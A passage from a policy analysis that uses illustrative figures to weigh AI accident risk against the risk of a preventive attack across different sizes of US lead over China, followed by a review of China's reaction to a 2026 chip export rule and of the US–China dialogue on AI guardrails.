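The next table uses invented numbers to combine the risk of an AI accident with the risk of a preventive attack. The calculation assumes the two events are independent, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − accident risk) × (1 − attack risk).

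| Case | Risk | Narrow lead | Moderate lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower likely to attack | Accident | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| | Attack | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| | At least one | 87.5% | 52.5% | 65% |
| Nuclear weapons deter attack | Accident | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| | Attack | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| | At least one | 87.5% | 51% | 17% |
| Follower gambles | Accident | 40% | 70% | 20% |
| | Attack | 0% | 5% | 10% |
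| | At least one | 40% | 71.5% | 28% |

A moderate lead is safest in the first case, which combines the Armstrong model with the theory of preventive war. The accident risks match the Armstrong formula with enmity at 0.8 and leads of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, or two, eight and 14 months if full precautions take 20 months. A wide lead is safest in the second case, which keeps the same accident risks but follows Fearon's argument that a secure nuclear arsenal gives the follower less to fear. A moderate lead is the most dangerous in the third case, where the accident risks follow the pattern of the Stafford model under high enmity. In that model, a follower that is behind but still capable gambles on an unsafe system.

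The first result requires a very high risk of attack. With the other figures unchanged, a wide lead would be safer than a moderate one if its attack risk were below about 46%. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low. If they are right, and the Armstrong model is right about caution, a wide lead is better. A wide lead would also be safer if resilience halved the attack risks in the first case, since the total risk would fall to 39% for a wide lead and 51% for a moderate one.

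But a wide lead may produce less caution than the Armstrong model predicts. If American companies kept racing each other, a wide lead might cut the accident risk only to 45%. An attack risk of about 14% would then be enough to make a moderate lead safer.

Beyond a certain point, a longer lead also stops making the leader more cautious. In the Armstrong model, with enmity at 0.8 and full precautions taking 20 months, a leader takes them all once it is 16 months ahead. A longer lead than that would give the follower more to fear without making an accident any less likely. If full precautions take only 10 months, the threshold is eight months, which is probably about the size of the current US lead. The case for a moderate lead is therefore much stronger if safety work is quick.

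The leader's caution depends on how far ahead it thinks it is, while the follower's fear depends on how far behind it expects to be. In the first case, if the leader thought its lead was narrow and the follower thought it was wide, the accident risk would be 87.5% and the attack risk 60%, for a total risk of 95%. If the beliefs were reversed, the total would be 12.5%. American boasts about dominance could therefore be dangerous if the companies still thought a rival was close behind.

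The two risks are probably not independent. An attack that destroyed the leader's data centres might prevent an accident, while fear of an attack might rush the leader and make an accident more likely. The totals also weight all disasters equally, although losing control of a very powerful AI could be much worse than a limited strike.

The attack risk of zero for a narrow lead may also be too low. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a single-round game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. If sabotage is advantageous even when rivals are close, narrowing the lead would not remove the danger.

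### The danger on the way to a wide lead

Each risk in the table is for a lead that lasts the whole race, but a country can't go from a narrow lead to a wide one without passing through a moderate one. In the third case, the moderate lead is the most dangerous. If the risks build up at a steady rate, and the leader spends half the race with a moderate lead and half with a wide one, the total risk is about 55%, compared with 40% if it had kept its lead narrow. Widening the lead reduces the total risk only if the moderate stage takes up less than about a fifth of the race.

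The follower may also react before the lead has widened. A government can announce a chip rule in a day, but the rule may take a year or more to affect the follower's best models. During that time, the follower knows what is coming and still has most of its strength. A public goal of a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028 gives it even longer notice.

The dangers of widening the lead matter even if a wide lead would be safe once it existed. In the second case, moving from a moderate to a wide lead cuts the total risk from 51% to 17%. Trying to widen the lead would do more harm than good if the attempt added an attack risk of more than about 41%. That is a high figure for a nuclear-armed follower, so the attempt is probably worthwhile. In the first case, a wide lead is already worse than a moderate one, and the dangers of getting there add to the total.

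Some ways of widening the lead probably alarm a rival more than others. Protecting American models from distillation keeps a rival from copying American work. Cutting off chips that the rival's companies already rent takes away something they depend on, which is more like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Speeding up AI development at home doesn't directly deny the rival anything, but it raises the risk of an accident.

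The leader could also say how wide a gap it wants. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If this became settled policy, China could expect to stay behind in chips without falling further behind. In the preventive-war formula, a steady gap gives the follower less reason to attack than a growing one. But Trump said this in a television interview, so Beijing would have little reason to rely on it.

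### How China has responded

In public, China has protested against the November chip rule and issued a warning, while trying to keep the dispute under control. The US Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November. It requires licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Head Topics reported that China's commerce ministry said the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

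Official Chinese accounts of the meeting quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent escalation and manage the differences they can't yet resolve. The Chinese summary of the talks did not mention chip controls, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist quoted in the same article, thinks Beijing aimed to drag things out and keep talking.

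If Kuo is right, Chinese leaders don't seem to think they are running out of time, since a government that expected to be at its rival's mercy within a year or two would gain little from delay. This fits Mazarr's account of Chinese experts, who saw the competition as gradual. But this is weak evidence about the future, because a government planning sabotage would not announce it, and the chip rule had barely begun to affect Chinese developers.

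Some people in China have been more alarmed. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes this remark to argue for a wider lead, but it could equally show that a sudden American advance frightens the follower. We can't infer what Chinese leaders think from one analyst's reaction.

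China can also retaliate in ways far short of an attack. It limits exports of rare-earth minerals, which many industries need. Shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, and Washington wants China to relax the limits. Chinese developers could also make their progress harder to see. Anthropic says they appear to be moving away from open-weight releases and keeping their best models to themselves. The reasons could be commercial, but the change would still make it harder for the United States to measure its lead.

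### The US–China dialogue

The two governments began a dialogue on AI during the same months. The state-run China Daily described the September talks as candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

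On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents through a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If each side believed the other's explanations, such a channel could prevent some of the false alarms that secrecy causes. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

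The Shenzhen meeting produced "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's report that gives few details. Bessent was more specific, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, reporting that Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

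If both governments kept to the military agreement, it would reduce the danger of automated escalation. It would not slow either country's developers or limit how far ahead one side could get. In the same interview, Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Washington is therefore trying to widen its lead while reassuring China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the chip restrictions could strain the improving relationship.

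Beijing will have several chances to respond before the chip rule has its full effect. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If Washington then refuses permission to most of the overseas suppliers that want to keep serving Chinese customers after the February deadline, Chinese leaders will have more reason to expect the gap to grow.
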